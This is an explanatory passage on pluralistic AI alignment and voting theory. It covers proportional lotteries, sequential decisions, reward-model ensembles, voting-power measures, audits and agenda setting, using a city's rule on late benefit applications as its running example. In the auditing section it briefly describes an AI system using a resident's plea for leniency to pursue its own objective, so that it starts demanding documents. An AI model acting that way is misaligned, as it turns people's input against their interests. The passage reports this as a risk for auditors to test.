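| β | A | B | C | Proportionality level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
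| 0 | 30% | 44% | 26% | 0.74 |
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 23% | 0.65 |
| 10 | 8% | 88% | 4% | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1% | 98% | 0.4% | 0.01 |

As β grows, the probability of choosing the option whose worst pairwise result is best approaches 1. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is that option, because its worst result is above 50% and every other option's is below. At β = 10 the city would not fully achieve either aim, because B could still lose and C's supporters would have about an eighth of their proportional chance.

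Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, using 100,000 sampled comparisons in each of 50 runs. They measured the win rate, which is how often people preferred the chosen film to one picked at random. At β = 0, the win rate was 0.599 and the proportionality level was 0.487, meaning that each film's probability of being chosen was at least 48.7% of its share of first choices. With a large β, the win rate rose to 0.778 and the proportionality level fell to 0, the same as under RLHF. Nash learning had a win rate of 0.771 and a proportionality level of 0. Groups that misreported their preferences raised their favourite's probability by an average of 0.061 under RLHF and 0.012 under Nash learning, but by less than 0.001 under the new rule with β = 1.

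The results for language models are weaker. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 comparisons from 1,000 simulated people who had ranked ten colours. In these experiments, the win rate is measured against the original model. The baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The researchers also trained on 52,000 general prompts, with GPT-4.1 simulating groups of people who wanted different levels of expertise or styles.

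| Task | Method | Win rate | Proportionality level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | β = 0 | 0.616 | 0.088 |
| Colours | β = 1 | 0.843 | 0.0003 |
| Colours | DPO | 0.857 | 0.000 |
| Expertise | β = 0 | 0.761 | 0.143 |
| Expertise | β = 1 | 0.764 | 0.127 |
| Expertise | DPO | 0.770 | 0.132 |
| Style | β = 0 | 0.840 | 0.501 |
| Style | β = 1 | 0.853 | 0.364 |
| Style | DPO | 0.848 | 0.379 |

The trade-off is clear for colours, but even the most proportional model gave one colour less than a tenth of its fair probability. The methods barely differ on expertise, which Kim and colleagues attribute to noise from using another model to judge which group each reply suited. None of these language-model tests used real people's preferences.

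### Sharing a series of decisions

Only one option can win a single decision, however carefully the rule sets the odds, but different groups can win at different times over a series of decisions. Suppose the city faces 100 decisions with two options each, and the same 60 residents always disagree with the same 40.

| Method | Decisions the 60 win | Decisions the 40 win | Residents satisfied per decision |
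|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Random ballot each time | 60 on average | 40 on average | 52 on average |
| Planned 60/40 division | 60 | 40 | 52 |

The average of 52 satisfied residents is 0.60 × 60 + 0.40 × 40. Proportionality satisfies eight fewer residents per decision, on average, than majority rule, whether or not the city uses chance. A random draw also makes the minority's share uncertain, since it could easily win as few as 30 decisions or as many as 50.

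The case for proportional sharing, like the case for lottery voting, depends on the same minority losing every time. If different residents lost each time, majority voting would satisfy each resident about 60 times in 100, and proportional sharing would leave everyone worse off.

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) studies rules that share decisions proportionally without a lottery. In each round, people say which options they approve of. One rule, Sequential Phragmén, adapts a method from 1894 for electing Sweden's parliament. Each decision carries a burden of 1, which the rule divides among the people who approve of the chosen option. The rule picks the option that keeps the highest total burden on any person as low as possible, so people who have won little so far get priority.

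In the city's first decision, the majority's option would put a burden of 1/60 on each of its supporters and the minority's would put 1/40 on each of its own, so the majority wins. A second win would raise each majority supporter's burden to 2/60, which is more than 1/40, so the minority wins next. The majority wins the third decision. The fourth is a tie, and the group that loses the tie-break wins the fifth. Everyone then has a burden of 0.05 and the pattern repeats, so the majority wins three of every five decisions.

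Chandak and colleagues prove a general guarantee that doesn't require anyone to define the groups beforehand. For example, if 40% of people agree with one another in 50 of 100 rounds, at least 20 of the 100 decisions must have the approval of someone in that group. But that person can differ from one decision to the next, so an individual member may approve of far fewer.

Other rules guarantee more to individual members but need information in advance. The Method of Equal Shares, for example, requires the total number of decisions. It gives everyone the same budget, charges supporters for each win, and picks the option that costs each supporter least. In the city's case, the majority wins the first 60 decisions and uses up its budget, so the minority wins the last 40.

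Proportional Approval Voting requires everyone's preferences for every round. It counts a person's first approved decision as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, and chooses the decisions that maximise the total. This also gives the minority 40 wins, which can come in any order.

The order matters if the series might stop early. *Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting* (2023) distinguishes global fairness over the whole period, local fairness at specified times along the way, and frequency-based fairness, which requires regular representation. Equal Shares is globally fair to the 40 residents, but if the city abandoned the scheme after 50 decisions, they would have won none of them. Sequential Phragmén's guarantee applies after every round.

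Teh (2026), in *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting*, calculates how much such guarantees can reduce total approval in the worst case. The weakest guarantee in the paper, justified representation, gives at least one success to any large enough group whose members agree. The loss it causes disappears when there are many more rounds than people. The city could satisfy it by giving the minority one decision out of 100, which lowers the average number of satisfied residents per decision from 60 to 59.8. Under the stronger, proportional guarantees, the worst-case loss can remain substantial even over many rounds.

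Proportional rules may lower average satisfaction only slightly when opinions don't divide people into two fixed camps. Chandak and colleagues applied their rules to ballots from elections in California and Colorado, each covering many offices and local questions. Proportional Approval Voting spread satisfaction more evenly than choosing the most popular option on each issue, while barely lowering the average.

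All of this assumes that decisions are separable, meaning that one can go one way and the next another without making either worse. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that many real issues are not fully separable. If the city accepted late applications in three months out of five and refused them in the other two, its decisions would match the residents' shares of opinion, but applicants with identical cases would get different answers.

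### One consistent rule for many cases

A city that needs consistency can apply one scoring rule to every case. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, ask whether such a rule can still share decisions proportionally. They consider rules that rank cases by a weighted sum of features, such as an applicant's income and waiting time. Proportionality means that a group that makes up 40% of the population should agree with the rule's order on at least 40% of pairs of cases, averaged over time.

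Averaging everyone's weights, the obvious method, can completely fail to represent a minority. If 60% of people want exactly the opposite weights from the other 40%, the average points in the majority's direction, and the minority disagrees with every ranking.

Baharav and colleagues treat each set of weights as an arrow and pick the arrow with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's. With the two opposed groups, the chosen arrow lies 72° from the majority's and 108° from the minority's. If cases are spread evenly in all directions, two arrows agree on a share of pairs equal to 1 − angle/180°, so the majority agrees with the ranking on 60% of pairs and the minority on 40%. They prove that this "angular mean" gives every group at least its share, for any number of groups, as long as the cases are spread evenly.

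In this extreme example, though, the weight on the disputed direction is only 0.31, while a direction that neither group cares about has a weight of 0.95. Much of the agreement is therefore accidental, just as a coin flip would match each side half the time. An applicant might reasonably prefer a clear majority rule to a ranking based mostly on something irrelevant.

Baharav and colleagues tested the method on people's estimated preferences about kidney allocation, food donations and Moral Machine dilemmas. People's weights were so similar that the angular mean and the ordinary average performed almost identically. Differences appeared only when the researchers limited the data to the two features people disagreed on most. In the kidney data, the least satisfied of 404 people agreed with the ordinary average on less than 0.1% of pairs and with the angular mean on about 0.8%. Each person's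 proportional share was 1/404, or about 0.25%, so only the angular mean gave that person at least a proportional share.

Proportional Sequential Borda, which adjusts its ranking to each batch of cases, reached about 19%. It repeatedly picks the Borda winner and reduces the influence of the people who contributed to that win. Using one fixed set of weights can therefore make the results much less proportional when people disagree strongly.

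### Keeping disagreement until deployment

Developers can also postpone the choice between the two aims. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a small ensemble of weighted reward models, each used to train its own policy. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every two responses, the total weight of the reward models that score the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it.

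If 60% of people prefer one response, a single reward model that ranks it higher in effect predicts that 100% do, which gives a squared error of 0.16. Two reward models with opposite preferences, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, have no error. The method doesn't require a record of who made which comparison, but it requires several people's judgments on the same pair of responses.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed for a given average error doesn't depend on the size of the population. They add models to the ensemble one at a time, training each on the remaining errors and then readjusting the weights. In tests on four data sets with Llama 3 8B, ensembles of two to four models often had a lower error than any single reward model could achieve, and improvement levelled off at around six models. One data set used scores from other models instead of human judgments.

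A low average error still allows large errors on particular pairs. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) studies the related problem of representing a population by a few rankings. It proves that with k representative rankings, where k is at least two, and a population of at least k + 2 people, no selection is guaranteed to be proportional on every pair.

At deployment, the system can use the ensemble to show users a range of responses, merge them into one, pick the policy that suits a particular user, or draw a policy at random according to the weights. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, suggest showing several responses when people legitimately disagree.

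A random draw from a calibrated ensemble can differ from a random dictatorship. In the city's case, an ensemble based on the residents' actual rankings would favour A 40% of the time. One based on the alternative rankings described earlier would fit every pairwise comparison equally well but favour A only 5% of the time. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of pairwise data.

### Which aim suits which task

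The rule on late applications is a good candidate for a majority winner because the city needs one rule for everyone and B is nobody's last choice. Proportional sharing would give at least 26% of the probability to each of two options that many residents rank last, and no later decision would make up for it.

Sharing makes more sense for a recurring choice, such as which neighbourhood hosts the city's advice session each month. One month's choice doesn't undermine the next, and the same neighbourhood might otherwise win every vote. Some uses of language models are similar. Halpern and colleagues recommend random draws from the ensemble for stories, images and recommendations, where variety is useful and one user's result doesn't bind anyone else.

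The choice between proportional shares and a majority winner can differ between decisions about the same system. Bachmann and colleagues list many points at which the public could influence AI development, including whether to build a system for a given use and what data to train it on. The decision whether to build can't be divided proportionally, but a developer could let groups each choose a share of the training data.

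Developers who can't agree on how much weight to give majorities or minorities can compare the results of different weightings before committing. Shapira and colleagues describe a method that computes a small portfolio of policies containing a near-optimal one for any aggregation rule in a wide range. Decision-makers could then judge how the policies behave instead of arguing about a parameter such as β.

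Sharing schemes rely on later wins to offset losses, so it matters whether a decision can be reversed. If one of the city's 100 decisions permanently closes its only homeless shelter, winning 40 routine decisions does little to make up for that loss to the people who needed it. Such a decision is better made separately, by a method that considers how much each person stands to lose.

Proportionality is least suitable where some answers are dangerous, and relaxing it doesn't solve the problem. If 1% of people would most like an assistant to explain how to make a poison, a proportionality level of 0.5 still requires the model to do so at least 5,000 times in a million requests.

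Halpern and colleagues show that developers can remove extreme reward models from an ensemble with little loss of calibration. They judge how extreme a model is by how often it disagrees with the population, so this method could remove a harmless minority view and keep a harmful popular one, and it does not replace a separate safety check.

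## Measuring how far people's input changes the outcome

A proportional rule can give the 40 residents who favour A (accept all late applications) two fifths of the city's decisions. A city hall that never consulted them could do the same by chance. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring how much the outcome depends on residents' input. Political scientists have worked on such measures since the 1940s, mostly for committees and elections, and much of their work also applies to AI systems.

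### Success, luck and decisiveness

Barry's distinction between luck and decisiveness leads to a simple equation:

success = decisiveness + luck

*Success Versus Decisiveness* (Laruelle, Valenciano and Martinez, 2006) gives exact definitions of success, decisiveness and luck for votes on two options. A voter is successful if the result is the one they voted for. A successful voter is decisive if voting the other way would have changed the result, and lucky if it would not have.

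Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, explain that calculating these probabilities requires both the voting rule and a voting model, which gives a probability to every possible pattern of votes. The oldest voting model treats all patterns as equally likely, as if each person voted by tossing a fair coin. Penrose used it in 1946 and Banzhaf in 1965, and the resulting probability of being decisive is now named after both of them.

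In a majority vote among n people, where n is odd, one person is decisive when the other n − 1 split evenly. As *Voting power and Qualified Majority Voting with a "no vote" option* (2008) sets out, the probability of this is the number of even splits divided by the number of all patterns:

power under majority rule = C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2^(n − 1)

In a majority vote among 101 people, one person's vote decides the outcome when the other 100 split evenly. If each of them is equally likely to vote either way, the probability of this is C(100, 50)/2^100, or about 0.080, where C(100, 50) is the number of ways to pick 50 people out of 100. The probability is roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters, so in a group a hundred times as large, each person has about a tenth of the power.

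A random draw needs a definition that allows for chance. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, defines a voter's power as the probability that the result is yes if the voter says yes, minus the probability that it is yes if the voter says no. If an official draws one ballot and follows it, this difference is simply the chance of drawing that voter's ballot:

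power under a random draw = 1/n

With 101 people, that is 0.0099. Majority rule seems to give everyone eight times as much power.

### How the voting model reverses the comparison

Now suppose that 1,001 people vote, and each independently favours the first option with probability p = 0.6. The chance that the others split evenly is

C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) × p^((n − 1)/2) × (1 − p)^((n − 1)/2)

This is about 3 in 100 billion. Under a random draw, each person's power is still 1 in 1,001, roughly 30 million times as much.

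| Voting model | Majority, 101 people | Draw, 101 people | Majority, 1,001 people | Draw, 1,001 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.080 | 0.0099 | 0.025 | 0.0010 |
| Everyone leans 60/40 | 0.010 | 0.0099 | 0.00000000003 | 0.0010 |
| Shared lean, size unknown | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

Which rule gives people more power depends on both the size of the group and how strongly it leans. Among 101 people who lean 60/40, majority rule and the draw give almost the same power, because a small group can still split evenly by chance. Among 1,001 people, majority rule gives more power than the draw only if the lean is weaker than about 54/46.

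The last row comes from a result by Philip Straffin, described in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023). Everyone has the same unknown probability of voting yes, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The number of yes votes among the other n − 1 people is therefore equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1. Only one of these n possibilities is an even split, so each person is decisive with probability 1/n, the same as in a random draw.

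Real elections look more like the last row than the first. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested the coin-toss model on US and European elections and rejected it. The paper found that the probability of a decisive vote was roughly proportional to 1/n, so it falls much faster as the electorate grows than the square-root formula predicts.

A claim that one rule gives people more power than another therefore has to specify a voting model. The coin-toss model suits a city that is choosing a rule for years of unknown questions and doesn't want to favour any side. *Voting in the European Union* stresses that the index based on this model measures potential power, since some coalitions are more likely than others. If the city already knows that residents lean 60/40 on late applications, the index badly overstates one resident's chance of affecting that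 decision. A resident's chance under the draw is 1/n in every voting model, because it doesn't depend on how anyone else votes.

Measuring only individual influence would miss most of what people can achieve by organising. If 1,001 people split 601 to 400, one person switching sides has no effect under majority rule. But if 101 people in the majority switch together, they reverse the result. If one vote drawn at random decides the outcome instead, the same 101 people change each side's chance of winning by only about ten percentage points.

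### Whether getting one's way is enough

In the 60/40 case with 1,001 people, each person gets the result they voted for 60% of the time under majority rule and 52% of the time under the draw. Majority rule therefore produces more success, even though it gives each person almost no power over the outcome. A city choosing between them needs to know whether success or power matters.

Laruelle and colleagues argue for success. Voters want good results, they say, and being crucial to a result matters less than getting it. They blame a mathematical coincidence for the attention that decisiveness has received. If all patterns of votes are equally likely, then

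2 × success = 1 + decisiveness

so ranking rules by one measure ranks them by the other. They prove that this holds for every voting rule only under the coin-toss model. In the 60/40 case, the left side is 1.2 and the right side is barely above 1.

The paper's main example is the Council of the European Union, where governments vote on laws. An earlier version, *Success versus decisiveness* (2004), compares voting rules for a council of 25 countries. Germany would be decisive about 6% of the time under the rule agreed in Nice in 2000, and about 31% of the time under a rule that a later convention proposed. But a proposal that Germany opposed would fail 99.2% of the time under the Nice rule and 93.0% under the other. A German government that mainly feared being overruled should therefore prefer the Nice rule, even though it would be decisive less often.

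Many people would judge a benefits assistant the same way. Someone who missed a deadline because of illness wants a fair answer, and may not mind that they had no part in writing the rule.

The argument for measuring influence starts with people whose success depends on someone else's goodwill. Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, mention the slave of a benevolent master, who may live well without any power. They measure influence by a person's menu, the set of outcomes the person can bring about by changing their report while everyone else's stays the same. In a yes-or-no vote, a decisive voter's menu contains both results, while any other voter's contains only one.

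Basteck and Lojkine compare strategyproof rules and prove that one rule gives a person an outcome at least as good as another does, whatever anyone's preferences are, if and only if the person's menu under the first rule always contains everything on their menu under the second. A strategyproof rule gives each person the best item on their menu, so adding items can't make their outcome worse. Conversely, if the first rule's menu lacks an item that the second rule's menu has, a person who likes that item best would do worse under the first rule. The proof assumes that any outcome could be somebody's favourite.

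This theorem weakens the case for judging a system by correspondence alone. A survey may show that a system's answers suit residents today, but not that the answers would still suit them if their preferences were different. Under a strategyproof rule, a stronger guarantee of this for everyone requires giving people larger menus.

Kolodny values influence for a different reason. *Rule Over None II* (2014) bases the case for democracy on social equality rather than on giving people what they want. On this view, people who have no say over decisions that others control are in an inferior position, even if they like every decision. Bistagnino (2025), in *Rescuing Democratic Representation From Equal Influence*, accepts that the question is important but doubts that Kolodny's principle of equal influence captures how citizens and their representatives interact.

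Success is a sensible standard for a single answer, but influence matters more for a system that keeps making decisions as people and circumstances change. Experiments can also distinguish the two. Keith Dowding, a political scientist whose work Lukes and Haglund criticise, proposes asking what happens when someone challenges a group's interests, because a powerful group can respond and a merely lucky one can't. With an AI system, a tester can similarly change a group's input and see whether the answer changes with it.

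### Three residents and a trained model

Suppose the hundred residents are a random sample from a city of 10,000. The city trains a model to match their first choices, which were 40% for A, 25% for B (accept applications with a reason) and 35% for C (refuse all). It then adopts the model's first sampled answer.

Maya chose B in the survey. Had she chosen A, the target for A would have been 41%, so a model that matched the target perfectly would have made A one percentage point more likely. With such a model, she has the same power as a voter in a lottery where one of a hundred ballots is drawn at random. Real models miss survey shares by much more than a point, so those errors may hide her effect.

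Omar was not in the city's sample. Before the sample was picked, he had a 1 in 100 chance of being included and, if included, a 1 in 100 chance of deciding the outcome. His overall chance of deciding was therefore 1 in 10,000, the same as in a lottery among all residents. Now that the sample is fixed, his power is zero. The model picks A 40% of the time whether or not he favours it.

Lena told the survey that she favoured C, but she switched to B after the model was trained. The model still gives C an extra percentage point because of her old answer. Her present opinion has no effect on the model, and the power of her past opinion now works against her.

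Replacing the model with an aggregation rule doesn't help Omar or Lena if the city applies the rule to the same stored ballots. Maya also loses her one point, because B wins both of its pairwise votes by such wide margins that no single ballot can change the result. All three could affect a new vote open to every resident if it were close enough.

| Resident | Model matched to the survey | Majority vote on the stored ballots | New majority vote |
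|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, surveyed | About 1 point | Only if close | Only if close |
| Omar, not surveyed | None | None | Only if close |
| Lena, changed her mind | Old answer only | Old answer only, if close | New answer, if close |

The important difference for Omar and Lena is whether the developer keeps updating the inputs. A reward model trained only once keeps the same inputs, even if it follows a well-chosen voting rule. If the developer surveys a new sample every year and retrains a matched model on it, the inputs stay current, with some delay.

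Predicting opinions from demographics can remove the link between what people think and the outcome. A method such as Demographic Pluralism uses census-style statistics and no survey answers, so the estimate would not change if Lena changed her mind, though it could change slightly if she earned a degree.

Other systems learn from survey respondents and then predict the opinions of similar people. This shifts influence from people outside the survey to people in it. If 5 respondents represent a group of 500 residents, each respondent's answer counts for 100 people. If only one person in the group responds, that answer counts for all 500. The predictions may be accurate in both cases, but residents who weren't surveyed can't correct what the system predicts about them.

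### Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment

Asking everyone again and retraining a model from scratch is expensive, so developers may put it off while opinions change. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes a cheaper way to keep a system's inputs current. The developer learns once what people have in common, then repeatedly measures what differs between them.

In the first stage, a large group of people compares pairs of responses. From these comparisons, the system learns a small number K of basic reward functions. One might respond to how caring an answer is and another to its respect for authority, although learned functions rarely have such clear meanings. Each person n then needs only K weights, and that person's predicted reward for a response y is

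R_n(y) = w_n1 × v_1(y) + … + w_nK × v_K(y)

where the v's are the basic functions and the w's are the person's weights.

The second stage runs each time the system answers. A language model writes several candidate responses, a jury of these personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, transfers its ballots to their next choices, and repeats until one option has a majority. Adding near-copies of a response doesn't change the result.

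In the third stage, new people answer a small selection of the original questions. The system keeps the basic functions fixed and fits only the new people's weights. According to earlier work that Freedman cites, ten comparisons can be enough to do this. The system then adds the new reward models to the pool of potential jurors.

Future opinions aren't available for testing, so Freedman simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each simulated person had weights on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman set the typical weights for each century by hand. The fitted reward models ordered 86% to 91% of response pairs the same way as the simulated people's true preferences.

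Juries of 30 then voted on answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. On gender equality, each century's jury preferred a different answer. In 7 of 9 cases, a jury from a single century chose the same answer under all four voting rules tested. When the jury included people from all three centuries, the four rules gave the same answer on only one of the three questions. Updating the jury can therefore make the choice of voting rule more important, because a jury that spans a period of change contains more disagreement. The experiment shows that the parts of the method work together, but the people were simulated from assumptions about history, so it doesn't show how well the method would follow real changes in opinion.

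Freedman also proposes a sliding window, in which jurors leave the pool after a fixed number of survey rounds. The error is the Wasserstein distance between the jury's values and the current population's. It is at most the sum of three terms:

error ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1) × δ/2

The first term comes from misjudging individual jurors' weights, and the second from having a limited number of jurors. In the third, ω is the number of rounds in the window and δ is the most that the population's values can move between rounds. The newest jurors are up to date, the previous round's are at most δ out of date, and so on up to (ω − 1) × δ for the oldest, so the average is at most (ω − 1) × δ/2. With yearly surveys and δ = 0.02, a five-year window adds at most 0.04 to the error. A one-year window makes this term zero but has only a fifth as many jurors, so the sampling error grows.

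Omar could join a later jury under this scheme. Lena's old reward model would keep producing votes for C until it left the window. If the city recruited her again, the same jury could include both her old and new opinions.

The fixed basic functions are a more serious limitation. If residents later come to care about something that none of these functions captures, such as whether the city shares applicants' data, no set of weights can express it. The bound leaves this out because it compares only the parts of people's values that the functions can represent. The bound also measures only correspondence with people's values, so a developer who guessed those values perfectly would have no error, even without asking anyone. People have power in Freedman's design because their own answers determine the jurors' weights.

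### Auditing a deployed system

Bachmann and colleagues offer a way to test any system, however it was built. They write it as a function

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

where X is the user's request, Pᵢ is what stakeholder i has said they prefer, and Y is the answer. In their example, a chatbot helps school students find university courses. Education authorities want it to cover both public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to mention scholarships, and eight institutions each want prominence for their own agenda.

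A system that ignores every stakeholder's preferences, so that f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = f(X), satisfies anonymity because swapping two stakeholders' preferences changes nothing. It passes only because Bachmann and colleagues don't count the developer as a stakeholder. If they did, swapping the developer's preferences with a resident's could change the answer, and the system would be recognizable as a dictatorship by the developer.

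A system that ignores everyone's input satisfies other axioms too. Participation requires that nobody gets a worse answer by stating their preferences than by staying silent, and such a system gives the same answer either way. Unanimity, as Bachmann and colleagues adapt it, forbids an answer if every stakeholder prefers another answer that the system could give. A system that always refuses late applications can't give any other answer, so it passes. An auditor should therefore test unanimity against a list of answers that the city could adopt, whoever controls that list, and should count how often inputs change the outcome as well as how often an axiom fails.

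Bachmann and colleagues suggest such counts because AI systems are too complex and too random for perfect guarantees. For the city, an auditor could change one resident's ballot at a time, rerun the system and count the residents whose ballots can change the outcome or its probability. The auditor could also replace all hundred ballots with the ranking A, B, C and count how often the system gives an answer other than A. Using the real ballots, the auditor could count how often a majority prefers another option to the system's answer. The table shows how four systems would score on these tests.

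| System | Residents who can change anything alone | Unanimity violations | Majority violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Matched model, frozen | 0 | 60% | 75% |
| Random draw from current ballots | 100 | 0% | 75% |
| Pairwise majority vote on current ballots | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The frozen model and the random draw behave identically on the real ballots, so an audit can tell them apart only by changing the ballots. It has to change groups of ballots as well as single ones, because no resident can affect the majority vote alone. If any eleven of the 60 residents who rank A last moved it to first place, A would win the majority vote. In the random draw, the same change would raise A's chance from 40% to 51%.

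Chance makes small effects hard to detect. If a resident's ballot raises A's probability from 40% to 41%, an auditor needs about 20,000 runs with the ballot and 20,000 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors. Reading the system's probabilities directly is much easier, if the developer allows it.

To test participation, the auditor removes people's ballots and checks whether those people prefer the new result. Instant-runoff voting, Freedman's main choice, fails this test in the city's case. With all hundred ballots, B is eliminated first, and C then beats A by 60 to 40. If 16 of the 40 residents who favour A stay away, A has only 24 ballots and is eliminated first. Those ballots pass to B, which beats C by 49 to 35. By voting, the 16 residents get their last choice, C, instead of their second choice, B. The auditor would have missed this by removing only one ballot at a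 time.

An AI system can also fail the participation test for reasons that don't apply to ordinary voting rules. Bachmann and colleagues warn that it may use people's stated preferences as information to pursue its own objective. For instance, a resident might ask for leniency because many late applicants have lost their documents, and the assistant might respond by starting to demand documents.

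When preferences form a cycle like the earlier one, every system scores 100% on the majority test, because whatever answer it gives, a majority prefers some other option. An auditor can deal with this by leaving out violations that no answer could have avoided.

Bachmann and colleagues also suggest a simpler comparison, between the answer with everyone's input and the answer with none. Suppose the assistant would choose B without ballots, and the answer changes to C when the city adds instant-runoff voting. Since 65 of the hundred residents prefer B to C, consulting them has produced a result that most of them like less.

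Over many decisions, the same reruns can show whether some groups never have any influence. Bachmann and colleagues describe a proportional standard, under which a group making up 40% of stakeholders should be able to influence at least 40% of decisions. Suppose a city settles a hundred yes-or-no questions by majority vote, and two fixed camps of 60 and 40 residents disagree on all of them. Reversing the larger camp's ballots changes every decision, while reversing the smaller camp's changes none.

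## Who sets the population, the options and the rule

An audit can show whether residents' ballots change the assistant's answers, but officials made decisions before the vote that can determine the outcome as much as the votes do. They decided that a language model would answer questions about benefits, that the city would consult a hundred people, and that those people would choose among three rules.

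### Decisions that come before the vote

| Decision | A choice the city could make | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build the system | Keep human advisers instead | Whether there is an assistant at all |
| Whom to ask | All residents, or only benefit claimants | Whose opinions can count |
| Questions and options | Leave out rule B | Which outcomes can win |
| Weights | Count claimants twice | How much each opinion counts |
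| Aggregation rule or distance measure | Plurality, Borda or a match to first choices | How opinions become an answer |
| Safety limits | Exclude illegal rules | Which popular answers the system withholds |
| Whether the result binds | Let the mayor reject it | Whether the vote decides anything |

Bachmann and colleagues put the decision whether to build an AI system first, because the people affected may object to any use of AI in a particular setting. For example, a resident who would rather talk to a person can't express that by ranking three rules for a chatbot.

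Developers often collect feedback from whichever raters are easiest to hire. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) instead proposes panels chosen by lot, with demographic quotas that make each panel resemble the public. The researchers caution that these quotas are imperfect proxies for values. A panel could match the public on age, gender and income and still lack people with experience relevant to the question.

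Weights can change the winner even when the ballots stay the same. If the city counted each of the 40 residents who favour A (accept all late applications) as two people, A would beat both other rules by 80 to 60. The city might have a good reason, such as these residents having the most to lose, but whoever sets the weights then decides the result. The designer of the lottery that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied has similar power, since people can start with unequal chances.

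Bachmann and colleagues want the public to set the weights too, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that developers can't override people's input with technical arguments. Someone still has to choose the council, but residents can challenge one public appointment more easily than dozens of weights inside a training program.

### Removing or reordering options

With all three rules on the ballot, B (accept applications with a reason) beats A by 60 to 40 and C (refuse all) by 65 to 35. If an official who favours refusal drops B, on the grounds that judging excuses takes too long, C beats A by 60 to 40. The city then adopts C even though 65 of the hundred residents prefer B, everyone voted honestly and the official counted correctly.

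A strategyproof rule doesn't prevent this, because the official isn't manipulating a ballot. Under random dictatorship, the 25 residents who favour B would write C instead, raising C's chance of being chosen from 35% to 60%.

If the city uses a matched model, the result also depends on how the developers remove B. If they survey residents again with only A and C, the new target is 40% A and 60% C. If they keep the old survey, block B and scale up the other two answers, the model gives A 53% of the time and C 47%, so A leads although most residents prefer C.

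The order of votes can matter as much as the list of options. In the earlier example of a majority cycle, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Suppose the city holds a vote between two rules and then puts the winner against the third. If A and B meet first, C wins in the end. If B and C meet first, A wins, and if A and C meet first, B wins. An official who knows the residents' rankings can therefore make any of the three rules win by choosing the order.

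Freedman gives a similar warning about juries of reward models. The choices of jurors, questions and voting rule all involve value judgments, and if developers make these choices without transparency or public input, an unrepresentative result can look democratic.

### Training choices that change whose ratings count

Developers make other decisions later, when they turn people's answers into training data. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, measured how much these decisions matter. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to judge a model's replies to prompts about gender. Each person rated five replies on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. The model had no safety filtering, so some replies were likely to be objectionable.

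About three people rated each reply, and they disagreed in 85% of cases. Some of the disagreement was related to gender and race. Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

The researchers then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the data. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' replies. The table shows how far toxicity fell compared with the untrained models.

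| Decision | Version | Fall in toxicity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Five points | 24.2 |
| | Three points | 22.5 |
| | Two points | 19.8 |
| Disagreement | Keep every rating | 24.2 |
| | Average the ratings | 22.9 |
| | Majority vote | 15.8 |
| | Use one person's rating | 14.6 |
| | Keep only unanimous cases | 3.9 |
| Training method | DPO | 15.9 |
| | GRPO | 2.0 |

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several replies and rewards those that score above the group's average. In the comparison with DPO, the researchers trained for emotional awareness as well as low toxicity, so DPO's figure is lower there than in the other rows.

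The choice of raters also mattered, but less. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 points less toxic than models trained on men's. Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote made a difference of 8.4 points, and choosing between DPO and GRPO made a difference of 13.9. A developer who carefully recruits a balanced group of raters could still change the model more by using majority labels out of habit than by recruiting that group.

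Keeping every rating may work better partly because it provides more data, since a majority vote leaves one label per reply. But averaging also leaves one label per reply and did much better than majority voting, so the amount of data isn't the whole explanation.

Ali and colleagues conclude that including more perspectives makes models safer. That holds for toxicity as judged by GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The experiment doesn't show which version best represents the 1,095 participants, some of whom may have wanted a blunter model. By choosing low toxicity as the measure of success, the researchers took a position on a question that divided their raters.

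### Collective Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses a language model to judge replies against a written list of principles, replacing many of the comparisons that people would otherwise make. Anthropic wrote the first list. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let about 1,000 Americans help write another.

Participants could propose principles as well as vote on other people's, so they had some control over the agenda. The organisers screened the proposals, kept those with enough support across opinion groups, merged similar ones and reworded them for training. A participant's influence therefore depended partly on those editorial decisions.

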